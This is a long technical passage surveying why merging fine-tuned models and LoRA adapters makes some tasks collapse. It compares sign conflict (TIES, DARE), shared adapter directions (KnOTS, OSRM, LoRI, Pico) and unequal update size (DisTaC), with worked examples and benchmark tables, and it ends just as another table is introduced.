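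2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining positive values and the remaining negative values, and take the sign of the larger total. On weight 2, the positive total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and the negative total is 0.8, so the sign is positive.
3. **Average the agreeing values.** Ignore zeros and values with the losing sign. On weight 2 this gives (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

The result is then multiplied by a coefficient, 1 by default, and added to the base weights.

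Weights 1, 3 and 4 show dilution. Each matters to one task, and plain averaging cuts the change to about a third, while TIES keeps it whole. Weight 2 shows a conflict. The maths and code adapters get roughly the change they were trained to make, but the medicine adapter's largest change, −0.8, becomes +0.6. If medicine depends on that weight, its performance could collapse while the other two tasks lose almost nothing. On this view, the task that suffers most is the one whose signs are most often overridden on the weights it needs. TIES chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude, not the one shared by more adapters, so medicine's sign would have been chosen if its change had been −1.3.

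Plain averaging had already given weight 2 the wrong sign for medicine, and TIES moved it further in that direction. TIES should therefore help a task when averaging only dilutes its weight changes, but it can hurt a task further when opposing changes already outweigh its own.

With LoRA, a sign election makes sense only on the product BA, because the signs inside A and B are arbitrary when taken separately. Setting some entries of BA to zero usually raises its rank, so the result no longer fits in two thin matrices of the original size.

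### Measuring the conflict

Three measures follow from this view. For two updates u and v:

- Sign-disagreement ratio = share of weights where u and v have opposite signs
- Magnitude-change ratio = Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ| ÷ (Σ|uᵢ| + Σ|vᵢ|)
- Cosine similarity = Σuᵢvᵢ ÷ (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Cao and colleagues add a fourth, which restricts the top of the magnitude-change ratio to weights with opposite signs. The untrimmed updates in the example give these values:

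| Pair | Sign disagreement | Magnitude change | Magnitude change, opposite signs only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 50% | 64% | 36% | 0.30 |
| Maths and medicine | 50% | 88% | 63% | −0.34 |
| Code and medicine | 50% | 88% | 52% | −0.40 |

The sign-disagreement ratio is the same for all three pairs, even though the maths and code changes have the same sign on the only weight that matters for both. The ratio counts a clash between two tiny values as much as a clash between two large ones, so researchers often remove the smallest values before counting. *PACT* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters trained on medical diagnosis. It computes the product BA for each adapter, keeps the larger half of the values, and counts the positions where at least one adapter's sign differs from the elected sign. While the adapters trained independently, the share of such positions rose from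 19.8% to 38.0% and the average cosine similarity between adapters fell from 0.61 to 0.18. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found fewer sign conflicts between models trained by reinforcement learning than between models trained on example answers, especially among the largest values.

A high count of sign disagreements can easily arise by chance. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, point out that two updates with normally distributed values and cosine c should agree in sign on a share 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π of the weights. Unrelated updates have a cosine of zero, so they disagree on half. Khan and colleagues tested the formula on fully fine-tuned versions of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. The formula predicted 65.0% agreement and they measured 66.5%, so counting signs added almost no information beyond the cosine. The count also rises automatically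 with the number of models. Eight unrelated updates all share a sign at only one weight in 128.

Yadav and colleagues found a similar amount of conflict between models trained on the *same* task. They merged ten fully fine-tuned BERT models for each of three language tasks. Task arithmetic, which leaves every conflict unresolved, scored within one point of TIES on all three. This is some evidence against the idea that frequent sign conflict ruins a merge. Cao and colleagues also found that none of their four measures reliably predicted lost performance.

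### Dropping changes at random

DARE ("drop and rescale") deals with the many small changes more crudely. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each value in an update to zero with probability p and multiply the remaining values by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one value in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The rescaling keeps each layer's expected output the same. They could drop 90% of the values from many fully fine-tuned models, and sometimes 99%, with little loss.

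They hoped that thinning would also reduce interference, since two updates thinned to 10% both keep a value at only 1% of weights. But the expected sum of the thinned updates equals the sum of the originals. Opposing changes at different weights still combine in the layer's output, which sums contributions from thousands of weights. Khan and colleagues' results are consistent with this reasoning. Adding four Laya updates at full strength lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. The loss was 9.6 points when DARE first dropped half the values and 9.5 when it dropped 90%.

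Random dropping also introduces an error of its own, which Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, analysed. Let cⱼ be the change that one weight's update makes to a given output, that is, the update times the input it multiplies. The error from dropping has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

√(p/(1 − p)) × √Σcⱼ²

The first factor is 3 when p = 0.9 and about 10 when p = 0.99. For drop rates above one half, Deng and colleagues prove a high-probability bound on the error that grows in the same way. The second factor is proportional to the size of the update, so the error is tiny compared with the base model's output when the update is small, but can be much larger than that output when the update is large.

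Yu and colleagues had already seen this limit, and they recommend DARE only when most changes are within about 0.002. WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, was built from Llama 2 with 500 billion tokens of extra training as well as fine-tuning, and many of its weights differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10% of the differences between the two models cut WizardCoder's HumanEval score from 63.4 to zero. Deng and colleagues report a similar failure for a maths model with large updates. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 with 10% dropped and to zero with 30% dropped. Removing the smallest 30% instead left the score at 61.0.

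DARE can also damage LoRA adapters. Deng and colleagues trained adapters for BERT and dropped 90% of their values. Accuracy on SST-2, the film-review task, fell from 94.3% to 48.1%, about chance level, while three other tasks lost between 7 and 9 points. A smaller rescaling factor brought SST-2 back to about 90%. Each adapter was used alone, so DARE can damage one task far more than others even without merging. Cao and colleagues blame this weakness for DARE's very large losses in their GLUE merges.

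### Whether TIES rescues the harmed tasks

If cancellation caused the collapses, resolving the conflicts should repair them. On average TIES does help. With tuned settings, Yadav and colleagues found that it beat the best rival method by between 0.7 and 3.6 points in five settings. The results for single tasks are more mixed. These are accuracies for fully fine-tuned T5-base models, a small language model, merged across seven tasks:

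| Task | Expert | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 94.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| QASC (science questions) | 98.3 | 93.3 | 88.6 |
| QuaRTz (qualitative reasoning) | 80.4 | 67.1 | 71.8 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 84.7 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| WikiQA (answer selection) | 95.5 | 94.1 | 82.5 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 64.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.1 |

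TIES scored higher than task arithmetic on five tasks and lower on QASC and WikiQA, the two where task arithmetic had scored highest. This spread the accuracy loss from merging more evenly, and normalised accuracy on the worst task, PAWS, rose from 78% to 84%. With the fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 image models, TIES improved on task arithmetic on all eight tasks, and the worst task rose from 66% to 71% of its expert's accuracy.

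None of those tasks had collapsed, however, whereas WikiQA did collapse on the larger T5-large. The WikiQA expert scored 96.0 and the base model 71.0, but the merged model scored only 59.1 with task arithmetic and 64.9 with TIES. Fisher merging, which weights each value by its estimated importance to its task and does not resolve signs, reached 88.6, though its average over the seven tasks was much lower than that of TIES. Electing signs therefore failed to recover a WikiQA skill that was evidently still recoverable.

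Cao and colleagues' LoRA merges show the same thing. In the three groups with published per-task figures, TIES reduced the loss on the collapsed task compared with averaging, from 78.0% to 70.8%, from 75.8% to 68.2% and from 62.8% to 57.1%, but all three tasks remained collapsed. In the second group, two other tasks that were already doing badly got worse, with losses rising from 40.2% to 54.8% and from 30.0% to 39.1%. In the third, one task's loss rose from 15.2% to 32.6%. TIES also failed to restore performance on WNLI in the Qwen2.5-7B merge on GLUE.

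TIES can even do far worse than task arithmetic. Yu and colleagues merged two fully fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models, one for following instructions and one for maths. The merged model scored 66.3 on GSM8K with task arithmetic and 15.8 with TIES. When they merged the instruction model with a code model, the result scored 31.7 on HumanEval with task arithmetic and zero with TIES. They suspect that trimming removed small weight changes that mattered. Yet when they merged all three models, TIES did better than task arithmetic on both tests.

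Later comparisons are not much kinder:

- *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that TIES usually improved on the base model, but only slightly, and by less than task arithmetic.
- *Souper-Model* (2025) reports severe losses in tool use with both TIES and DARE.
- In *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026), TIES on its own consistently failed to produce usable output.

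Where TIES does help, much of the benefit may come from the size of the merged update and not from its signs. Averaging only the agreeing values gives a larger update than averaging everything, and a larger coefficient would do that too. Khan and colleagues separated the two effects by merging four specialised versions of Laya and measuring how much of each one's gain over a common fine-tuned model survived:

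| Merge | Mean gain kept |
|---|---|
| Plain average (coefficient 0.25) | 52% |
| Trimming only | 31% |
| Sign election only | 59% |
| TIES, usual setting | 64% |
| TIES, best setting | 76% |
| Plain sum, coefficient 0.5 | 75% |

Doubling the coefficient of the plain average worked as well as the best version of TIES. Khan and colleagues chose both settings on the test questions, so both figures are somewhat optimistic, but the comparison is fair. At full strength, the merged model kept between 56% and 74% of the gain on three skills but was worse than the starting model at resisting instructions planted in the text (−22% of the gain). Halving the coefficients raised that figure to 56% without resolving any sign conflicts.

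Yadav and colleagues' own ablation suggests the same thing. Removing the sign election lowered performance by 1.4 points on T5-base and 1.1 on the (IA)³ adapters, while fixing the coefficient at 1 instead of tuning it lowered performance by 2.5 and 5.2 points.

Sign conflict could still cause some collapses, because TIES does not help a task whose signs are outvoted. When Huang and colleagues used patches to restore one task's largest missing weight changes, accuracy fell on every other task, which suggests that tasks compete for the same weights. But the patches restored the size of the changes as well as their sign, so this result cannot show that opposite signs were the cause.

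## Second explanation: adapters that use the same directions

Counting sign conflicts compares two updates one weight at a time. But a layer multiplies its whole input by its whole matrix, so an adapter can disturb another task without changing any of the weights that task's adapter changed. Several research groups therefore look for interference in the adapters' *directions*, meaning the combinations of input values an adapter responds to and the combinations of output values it changes.

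In an example with two rank-1 adapters, adapter 2 has one input direction a₂ and one output direction b₂. For an input x, it adds b₂ × (a₂·x) to the layer's output. If x comes from task 1, this addition is unwanted, and it is zero only if a₂ is orthogonal (at right angles) to x. In the table, x is (2, 0), and adapter 1 has a₁ = (1, 0) and b₁ = (1, 0), so adapter 1 alone adds (2, 0).

| a₂ | b₂ | a₂·x | Adapter 2 adds | Both adapters add | Cosine of the two updates |
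|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1.2 | (0, 1.2) | (2, 1.2) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0) | (3.2, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | 1.2 | (−1.2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | −0.6 |

With b₂ = (0, 1), adapter 1 changes only the top-left weight of the matrix and adapter 2 changes only the bottom row. The updates have no sign conflict and their cosine is zero, but task 1's output still moves by 1.2. With b₂ = (−1, 0), adapter 2 cancels more than half of what adapter 1 learned to add. Making a₂ orthogonal to a₁ does not guarantee that interference is prevented, because task 1's inputs rarely lie exactly along a₁. For example, an input of (2, 1) would activate even the orthogonal adapter in the top row.

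### Measuring shared directions

Singular value decomposition splits a higher-rank adapter into rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction (the right singular vector) and an output direction (the left singular vector). *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging* (2025) presents a merging method designed to preserve these pairings.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *Crowded in B-Space*, measure *subspace overlap*. They describe the output directions of each adapter by r perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, and compute

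O_B(i, j) = (1/r) × ‖QᵢᵀQⱼ‖²

The output overlap is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors, divided by r. It is 0 when the two adapters' output directions are orthogonal to each other and 1 when they span the same space. O_A is the same measure for the input directions. For rank-1 adapters, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36.

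Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, combine both sides in one score, *Singular Task Interference*:

STI = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

U holds the output directions of all the tasks side by side, V holds their input directions, and Σ holds the sizes. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's product with itself. For two rank-1 adapters of size 1, with the sum of absolute values as the norm, the score is 2 × |a₁·a₂| × |b₁·b₂|. The scores for the table's rows, in order, are 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.2. The score is 0 when b₂ = (0, 1), despite the disturbance, and it is the same for an adapter that strengthens task 1's output as for one that cancels it.

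*Model Merging* (2026) calls the score a heuristic because the field has no agreed formal definition of interference. It justifies the score by noting that merges improve when the score falls. Gargiulo and colleagues' method, TSV-M, keeps the largest pieces of each update and then replaces U and V with the nearest matrices whose columns are all orthogonal. When used to merge eight fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models, it reached an average accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 70.8% for task arithmetic. With 20 tasks, the averages were 77.1% and 60.5%.

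### Whether low rank makes merging harder

Adapters seem harder to merge than fully fine-tuned models, at least in vision. Gargiulo and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models on eight tasks, and the result had a normalised accuracy of 76.6%. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* reports 63.7% for rank-16 LoRA adapters with the same method, tasks and base model. On ViT-L/14, the figures were 88.7% for fully fine-tuned models and 74.4% for adapters.

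Normalised accuracy understates the difference. The LoRA experts averaged 84.1%, and their merge averaged about 51%. Gargiulo and colleagues measured 48.3% for the base model, so the merge kept only about 8% of the accuracy the adapters had added, whereas the fully fine-tuned merge kept roughly half of its experts' gain. The comparison combines results from two papers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by a detail of the set-up.

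Researchers disagree about the reason. According to *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025), full fine-tuning can spread an update over many directions, while LoRA forces updates for different tasks into the same few dominant ones, where they interfere. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* argues instead that because each adapter is restricted to a small subspace, adapters for different tasks are unlikely to use the same one. *LoRA on the Go* (2025), which selects and merges adapters for each input, also argues that low rank should reduce conflict by confining every change to a small subspace. It supports this with a direct analysis of the 20 adapters it selected and merged and with stable performance across benchmarks, but selected adapters are presumably more compatible than 20 random ones.

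Low rank cannot fully explain the interference. The KnOTS experiments described below covered adapters of ranks from 4 to 768, the full width of the model. KnOTS improved TIES by 6 points at rank 4 and by 4 points at full rank. Some LoRA merges also work well. Plain task arithmetic kept 90.2% of the individual adapters' accuracy when it merged six Llama 3 8B adapters, all trained to judge how two sentences relate.

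### A common basis for all the adapters

KnOTS is designed to correct misalignment between updates. The evidence for this misalignment comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the outputs of two updates vary across the same inputs. CKA was high between updates from full fine-tuning and much lower between LoRA updates for the same tasks.

*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* adds a toy example to show that orthogonal updates can still destroy each other's effects. A model computes w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and both weights start at zero. Model 1 learns the weights (1, 1) and gives a positive output for positive x. Model 2 learns (−1, 1) and gives a positive output for negative x. The updates are orthogonal, but their sum is (0, 2), which outputs zero for everything. Unequal coefficients preserve one model's behavior but lose the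 other's. However, the example also contains an ordinary sign conflict on w₁, which TIES would detect.

KnOTS has three steps:

1. Place the full updates for a layer side by side and apply singular value decomposition. Each update then equals UΣVᵢᵀ, with U and Σ common to all tasks and Vᵢ specific to task i.
2. Merge the Vᵢ by an existing method such as TIES.
3. Multiply the result by U and Σ and add it to the base weights.

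If the second step is plain addition, the result equals the ordinary sum of the updates. He and colleagues also point out that such a change of basis preserves all the information in an update. KnOTS therefore helps only methods that treat some values differently from others. With TIES, the sign vote now applies to how much of a shared output direction to use, rather than to a single weight.

These are normalised accuracies for the eight ViT-B/32 adapters:

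| Task | Task arithmetic | TIES | TIES with KnOTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 82.0 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 73.6 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 48.8 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 42.1 | 36.8 | 48.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.1 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 71.5 | 69.4 | 70.9 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.2 | 44.6 | 53.8 |
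| Mean | 63.7 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

Nearly all of the 4.3-point gain came from traffic signs, digits and house numbers, which were three of the four worst tasks. EuroSAT, the fourth, did not improve. On the worst task, the merged model still lost more than half of the expert's accuracy. Combining KnOTS with DARE and sign election gained only 0.2 points (63.7% to 63.9%).

This is decent evidence that TIES works better in a common basis. It does little to explain why adding adapters causes harm, because KnOTS leaves a plain sum unchanged.

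*PGSB* (2026) objects that the adapters share only output directions, while the input side stays separate. But the reverse arrangement, with a shared input basis, did worse, at 65.4%. In *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging*, Lu, Li and colleagues report a different weakness, which is that singular value decomposition mainly captures what the tasks have in common. They get better merges by adding CUR decomposition, which approximates a matrix using its own rows and columns and keeps more of what is specific to each task.

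### Controlling the input factor

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, go after the unwanted addition directly. For a hidden state h₁ from task 1, adapter 2 adds B₂A₂h₁, which would be zero if A₂h₁ were zero. Their method, OSRM, chooses A₂ before training so that it responds as little as possible to the other tasks:

1. Run sample inputs from the other tasks through the model and collect the hidden states entering each layer in a matrix H.
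2. Compute S = HᵀH/(k − 1), where k is the number of samples. S records how strongly those states vary in every direction.
3. Set the rows of A₂ to the r eigenvectors of S with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions the other tasks use least.
4. Train the adapter as usual.

If the other tasks' hidden states have a mean square of 9 along one direction and 0.1 along another, OSRM selects the direction with 0.1. A₂'s response to those hidden states usually cannot be exactly zero, because the ones Zhang and Zhou collected spanned every available direction. They leave B₂ unconstrained so that the adapter can still learn its own task. Freezing A₂ at the chosen directions lowered single-task accuracy, possibly because, when tasks share a base model, a direction that carries little information about the other tasks can also carry little about the adapter's own. Zhang and Zhou therefore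 let A₂ train, and it moved by at most about 14%.

On eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large adapters and task arithmetic, OSRM helped a lot:

| Task | Expert | Merged | Expert with OSRM | Merged with OSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 68.8 | 18.6 | 66.3 | 32.3 |
| MNLI | 89.1 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| MRPC | 91.7 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 77.7 |
| QNLI | 94.2 | 73.8 | 94.6 | 86.8 |
| QQP | 89.4 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
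| RTE | 83.0 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 80.1 |
| SST-2 | 96.3 | 87.2 | 96.1 | 91.6 |
| STS-B | 91.9 | 75.1 | 92.2 | 78.0 |
| Mean | 88.1 | 70.0 | 87.9 | 76.6 |

CoLA gained the most points with OSRM but remained by far the worst task. Its score here is a correlation, on which guessing gets about zero. OSRM reduced the total loss, but CoLA's share of that loss went from 35% to 38%.

On T5-large, the mean score rose from 53.0 to 55.8, but MRPC fell from 44.9 to 28.9, where the expert scores about 90. The lowest share of its expert's score that any task kept fell from 39% to 32%. So a fix that targets the right term can raise the average and still make the worst case worse.

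*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that needs no data from the other tasks. It gives each adapter its own random A, freezes A, and trains only B. Independent random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the updates are nearly orthogonal too. A dense version trains all of B, and a sparse version trains only 10% of its values. The team merged four Llama-3-8B adapters by adding the products of their A and B matrices. The table gives the relative loss of each against an expert trained the same way.

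| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Dense LoRI | Sparse LoRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 2.4% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 10.2% | 11.7% | 27.9% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 62.5% | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7.9% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

Dense LoRI is the only repair in this family clearly shown to prevent a collapse. The ordinary merge cut the code score from 34.7 to 13.0, while the LoRI merge cut it only from 43.2 to 40.5.

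It is much less clear that orthogonality was the reason. Ordinary LoRA also starts from a random A, and Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, found that A hardly changes direction during training. Adapters trained from different random seeds should therefore be nearly orthogonal already. Orthogonal updates also don't remove the unwanted addition, because nothing makes a random A₂ respond less to task 1's inputs than to task 2's. The same problem remains when the adapters' outputs are orthogonal. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) makes them exactly orthogonal by letting at most one adapter at a time contribute to each output value, but task 1's output still contains the values that adapter 2 supplied.

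The sparse version's results also fit the theory poorly. The positions trained for any two tasks overlapped in only about 1% of B, yet the sparse merge did worse than the dense one on every task. DARE also brought the ordinary adapters' code score back to 34.1, almost the expert's level, without deliberately making the adapters orthogonal. However, it lowered the scores on the other three tasks, with maths falling to 48.9 and refusals to 74.1.

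### Shared output directions

Tang and Yang attribute the interference to the B matrix. They trained adapters for maths, coding, finance and medicine on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50,000 examples for each, and applied them to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The adapters overlapped more in B than in A for at least 95% of layer pairs at rank 8, and for all pairs at higher ranks.

The difference is smaller than it looks in the raw figures. Random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average. In this model, both matrices take 4,096 inputs, but the query matrix has 4,096 outputs and the value matrix only 1,024, so at the same rank, the average chance overlap between output subspaces is four times as high for the value matrix.

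| Matrix | Rank | Overlap in B | By chance | Overlap in A | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Query | 64 | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Value | 8 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Value | 64 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

In the query matrix, B overlaps far more than expected by chance. In the value matrix at rank 64, B's overlap is barely above chance, and most of the gap between B's overlap and A's arises because the matrix has fewer outputs than inputs. Chance also explains much of the increase in overlap with rank. However, the measure counts every direction equally, although a few directions account for most of each B, so those directions could overlap more than the average suggests.

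Tang and Yang argue that averaging does harm by weakening the task-specific parts of the updates relative to the part they share. Suppose each of T updates has a part of size a along one shared direction and a part of size b along its own private direction. Averaging leaves the shared part at a and reduces each private part to b/T. With four adapters, the ratio of the shared part to each private part becomes four times what it was before merging.

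Their method, Pico, reduces the shared directions before merging:

1. Place the B matrices side by side and apply singular value decomposition.
2. For each output direction j, compute sⱼ, its share of the total squared size, and multiply that direction in every B by 1/(1 + (T − 1)sⱼ). A direction with a tiny share stays almost unchanged, and one with the entire total shrinks to 1/T.
3. Merge as usual, then rescale the merged update to the average size of the original ones.

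The scores below are averages over two tests per field, for adapters of rank 16.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Finance | Medicine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each field's own expert | 28.3 | 36.0 | 54.8 | 59.5 | 44.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.7 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 58.4 | 40.9 |
| Task arithmetic with Pico | 30.7 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 44.3 |
| TSV-M | 26.4 | 15.7 | 44.9 | 52.0 | 34.7 |
| TSV-M with Pico | 28.8 | 29.4 | 52.6 | 61.4 | 43.1 |

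Pico performed nearly as well as the separate experts. TSV-M works well on fully fine-tuned image models, but it did badly here and scored less than half as much as the expert on coding. Forcing the tasks' singular vectors apart, which can prevent a collapse, can evidently also cause one.

To show that B is the source, Tang and Yang also reduced shared directions in A, which lowered the task-arithmetic mean from 40.9 to 39.2, and in the full update, which lowered it to 37.4. But reducing them in B without the final rescaling also lowered the mean, to 39.1. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary merge with only the rescaling applied. This is a serious omission because Khan and colleagues matched the best version of TIES just by using a larger coefficient.

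Another problem is that the sharing score measures how large a direction is, not how many tasks use it. For example, two rank-1 adapters of sizes 3 and 1 with orthogonal output directions share nothing, but their directions score 0.9 and 0.1. Pico shrinks the larger adapter to 1.58 and the smaller to 0.91, so the ratio of their sizes falls from 3 to about 1.7. Some of Pico's benefit may therefore come from making the adapters more similar in size.

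The result may not hold for other kinds of adapter. *MORE* (2026) tried the same damping on image-generation adapters, each trained to depict one subject, and found no significant effect. These adapters strongly shared output directions in only about 25 of 342 layers.

### Too misaligned or too similar

The measurements behind the KnOTS and Pico diagnoses are compatible, although the diagnoses sound contradictory. In its common linear form, CKA ignores rotations of the output. Two adapters that respond to the same inputs can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if they write to entirely different output directions, while two that respond to unrelated inputs have a CKA near 0 even if they write to the same output direction. Low CKA between LoRA updates mostly reflects misalignment on the input side (A), whereas Pico measures overlap on the output side (B), and adapters can easily have both.

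Ban and Ji found this pattern in LLaMA2-7B adapters for classification and summarisation. The A matrices were highly similar when the adapters shared a random seed, even for different tasks, and had little in common when the seeds differed, even for the same task. The B matrices were moderately similar across tasks and seeds. It would therefore be more accurate to call A seed-specific than "task-specific", the term Tang and Yang use. Adapters trained from one seed may overlap in a quite different pattern from adapters trained from different seeds.

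Different input directions combined with shared output directions could plausibly cause more interference than either condition alone. If two adapters share both input and output directions, each supplies roughly the change the other needs. If they share only output directions, adapter 2 adds an amount unrelated to task 1 in the direction that adapter 1 uses, as in the last two rows of the opening table. The better result of KnOTS with a shared output basis is consistent with this, but none of these experiments varied input and output directions independently.

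"Misalignment" also has a narrower meaning: two adapters can hold their rank-1 pieces in different orders, even if they learned the same task. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) merged an adapter with a randomly reordered copy of itself, and performance fell. Reordering the pieces does not change the product BA, so the loss came from averaging A and B separately, which multiplies parts of one copy's B by parts of the other's A that don't match. Adding the products instead removes this misalignment, but not the conflict between what the tasks have learned, which the paper treats as a separate source of damage.

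OSRM and Pico are easier to reconcile. OSRM changes A before training, so B can adjust during training. Pico's test changed A after training, and it removed the directions A shared with other adapters' A matrices. Other tasks' inputs may not use those directions.

### Which task loses most

Most of these measures cannot, even in principle, identify which task a merge will harm. Singular Task Interference gives one number per layer for all the tasks together. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) computes the squared distance between the merged update and each task's own update, relative to the size of that task's update, but then averages the results over all tasks. Subspace overlap is symmetric between adapters, so in a merge of two it cannot explain why one task collapses and the other survives.

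With four adapters, each task at least has its own average overlap with its partners. Tang and Yang's query-matrix figures at rank 16 allow a small test against the losses under task arithmetic:

| Task | Mean overlap in B with partners | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.036 | 21.5% |
| Finance | 0.037 | 8.0% |
| Maths | 0.036 | 5.8% |
| Medicine | 0.027 | 1.9% |

Medicine has the lowest overlap and the smallest loss, as the theory would predict. But coding lost almost four times as much as maths with practically the same overlap. Tang and Yang suggest that coding is harder to preserve because it contributes less than the other tasks to the dominant shared directions. In that case the task that shares least would lose most, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. They observed coding's smaller contribution in one matrix of one layer. Overlap does not track the average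 loss well either. As the rank increased from 8 to 64, overlap in the query matrix rose fivefold, while the mean score of the plain merge went from 42.9 to 40.9, then to 47.5, then to 42.6.

Methods that keep a limited number of directions per task suggest another possible explanation. *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026) points out that some updates are spread over many directions and others over few, so keeping the same number for every task removes more from the widely spread updates. *AdaRank* (2025) found that even the largest direction of one task's update can harm the other tasks more than it helps its own. Both findings concern which directions a merging method should keep, whereas a plain sum of LoRA products keeps them all.

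Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, in *No Task Left Behind*, come closer to predicting performance on each task. They compare the singular directions of a task's own update with those of the merged update and find that closer alignment correlates strongly with a larger improvement over the base model. But alignment measures how much of a task's update survived the merge. It does not explain why one task's update survived and another's did not.

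The quantity in OSRM is better suited to the question because it is not symmetric. In the opening example, adapter 2 with a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) adds 1.2 to the output for task 1's input (2, 0). If task 2's inputs look like (0, 2), adapter 1 adds nothing to the output, since a₁·(0, 2) = 0. Merging therefore interferes with task 1 but not task 2, even though the overlap between the adapters' input directions is 0.36 in either order. Zhang and Zhou use the quantity to design adapters, not to forecast losses. A forecast would also need to account for how sensitive each task is to a shift in a given direction, since the same shift of 1.2 could ruin one task and leave another's answers unchanged.

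## Third explanation: adapters of unequal size and tasks of unequal sensitivity

A third explanation attributes collapse to differences in the size of the weight updates and in how steeply each task's loss, the error that training minimises, rises when the weights change. Cosine similarity and subspace overlap compare only the directions of updates, not their lengths. But an update five times as long as another moves the merged model five times as far, and even a small move may sharply raise the loss on the other task.

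### How a large update takes over a merge

The usual measure of an update's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose two orthogonal updates u and v have norms 1 and 5. Their average, (u + v)/2, has norm √(1² + 5²)/2 ≈ 2.55. The cosines with the average are then:

- for u: 0.5 ÷ (1 × 2.55) ≈ 0.20
- for v: 12.5 ÷ (5 × 2.55) ≈ 0.98

The average points almost exactly along the larger update. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, prove the general version for two orthogonal updates and conclude that the merged model will behave like the expert with the larger update and lose the other task. The same arithmetic extends to more updates:

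| Norms of the orthogonal updates | Cosine of each small update with the average | Cosine of the large update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.71 | – |
| 1 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Eight of 1 | 0.35 | – |
| Seven of 1 and one of 5 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

A merged model can still perform a task well when that task's update has a low cosine with the merged update. Adding the large update v leaves the small update u in the sum at full strength. Merges of eight orthogonal updates of equal size can work well, even though each update has a cosine of only 0.35 with their average. The large update does harm only if it disturbs the outputs on the other task's inputs, which it can do even when the two updates are orthogonal.

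Unequal size can also do harm through the merging coefficient. Suppose the updates are orthogonal and the model breaks down when their sum has a norm above 2. Two updates of norm 1 can be added at full strength, since their sum has norm 1.41. Updates of norms 1 and 5 need a common coefficient of about 0.39, so the smaller one keeps only 39% of its trained strength. Its task then suffers from dilution as well as interference.

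### One expert with a higher learning rate

Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect of update size on CLIP ViT-B/32, fully fine-tuned on the usual eight image tasks. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and kept the number of steps at 2,000. This made the updates 5 to 7 times as large but left the experts about as accurate. They ran eight merges, each with one large update and seven ordinary ones, and averaged the results.

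Their repair, DisTaC, treats the large update before merging:

1. Multiply it by a factor that brings its norm down to the mean norm of the other seven.
2. Starting from these weights, train for 500 steps to reproduce the original expert's predictions on unlabelled images from the task. This is knowledge distillation. A penalty keeps the weights close to where they started.
3. Merge as usual.

The table shows mean normalised accuracy in percent. Iso-CTS, the method of Marczak and colleagues, scales all the directions it retains to the same size. WUDI-Merging is another method that needs no data.

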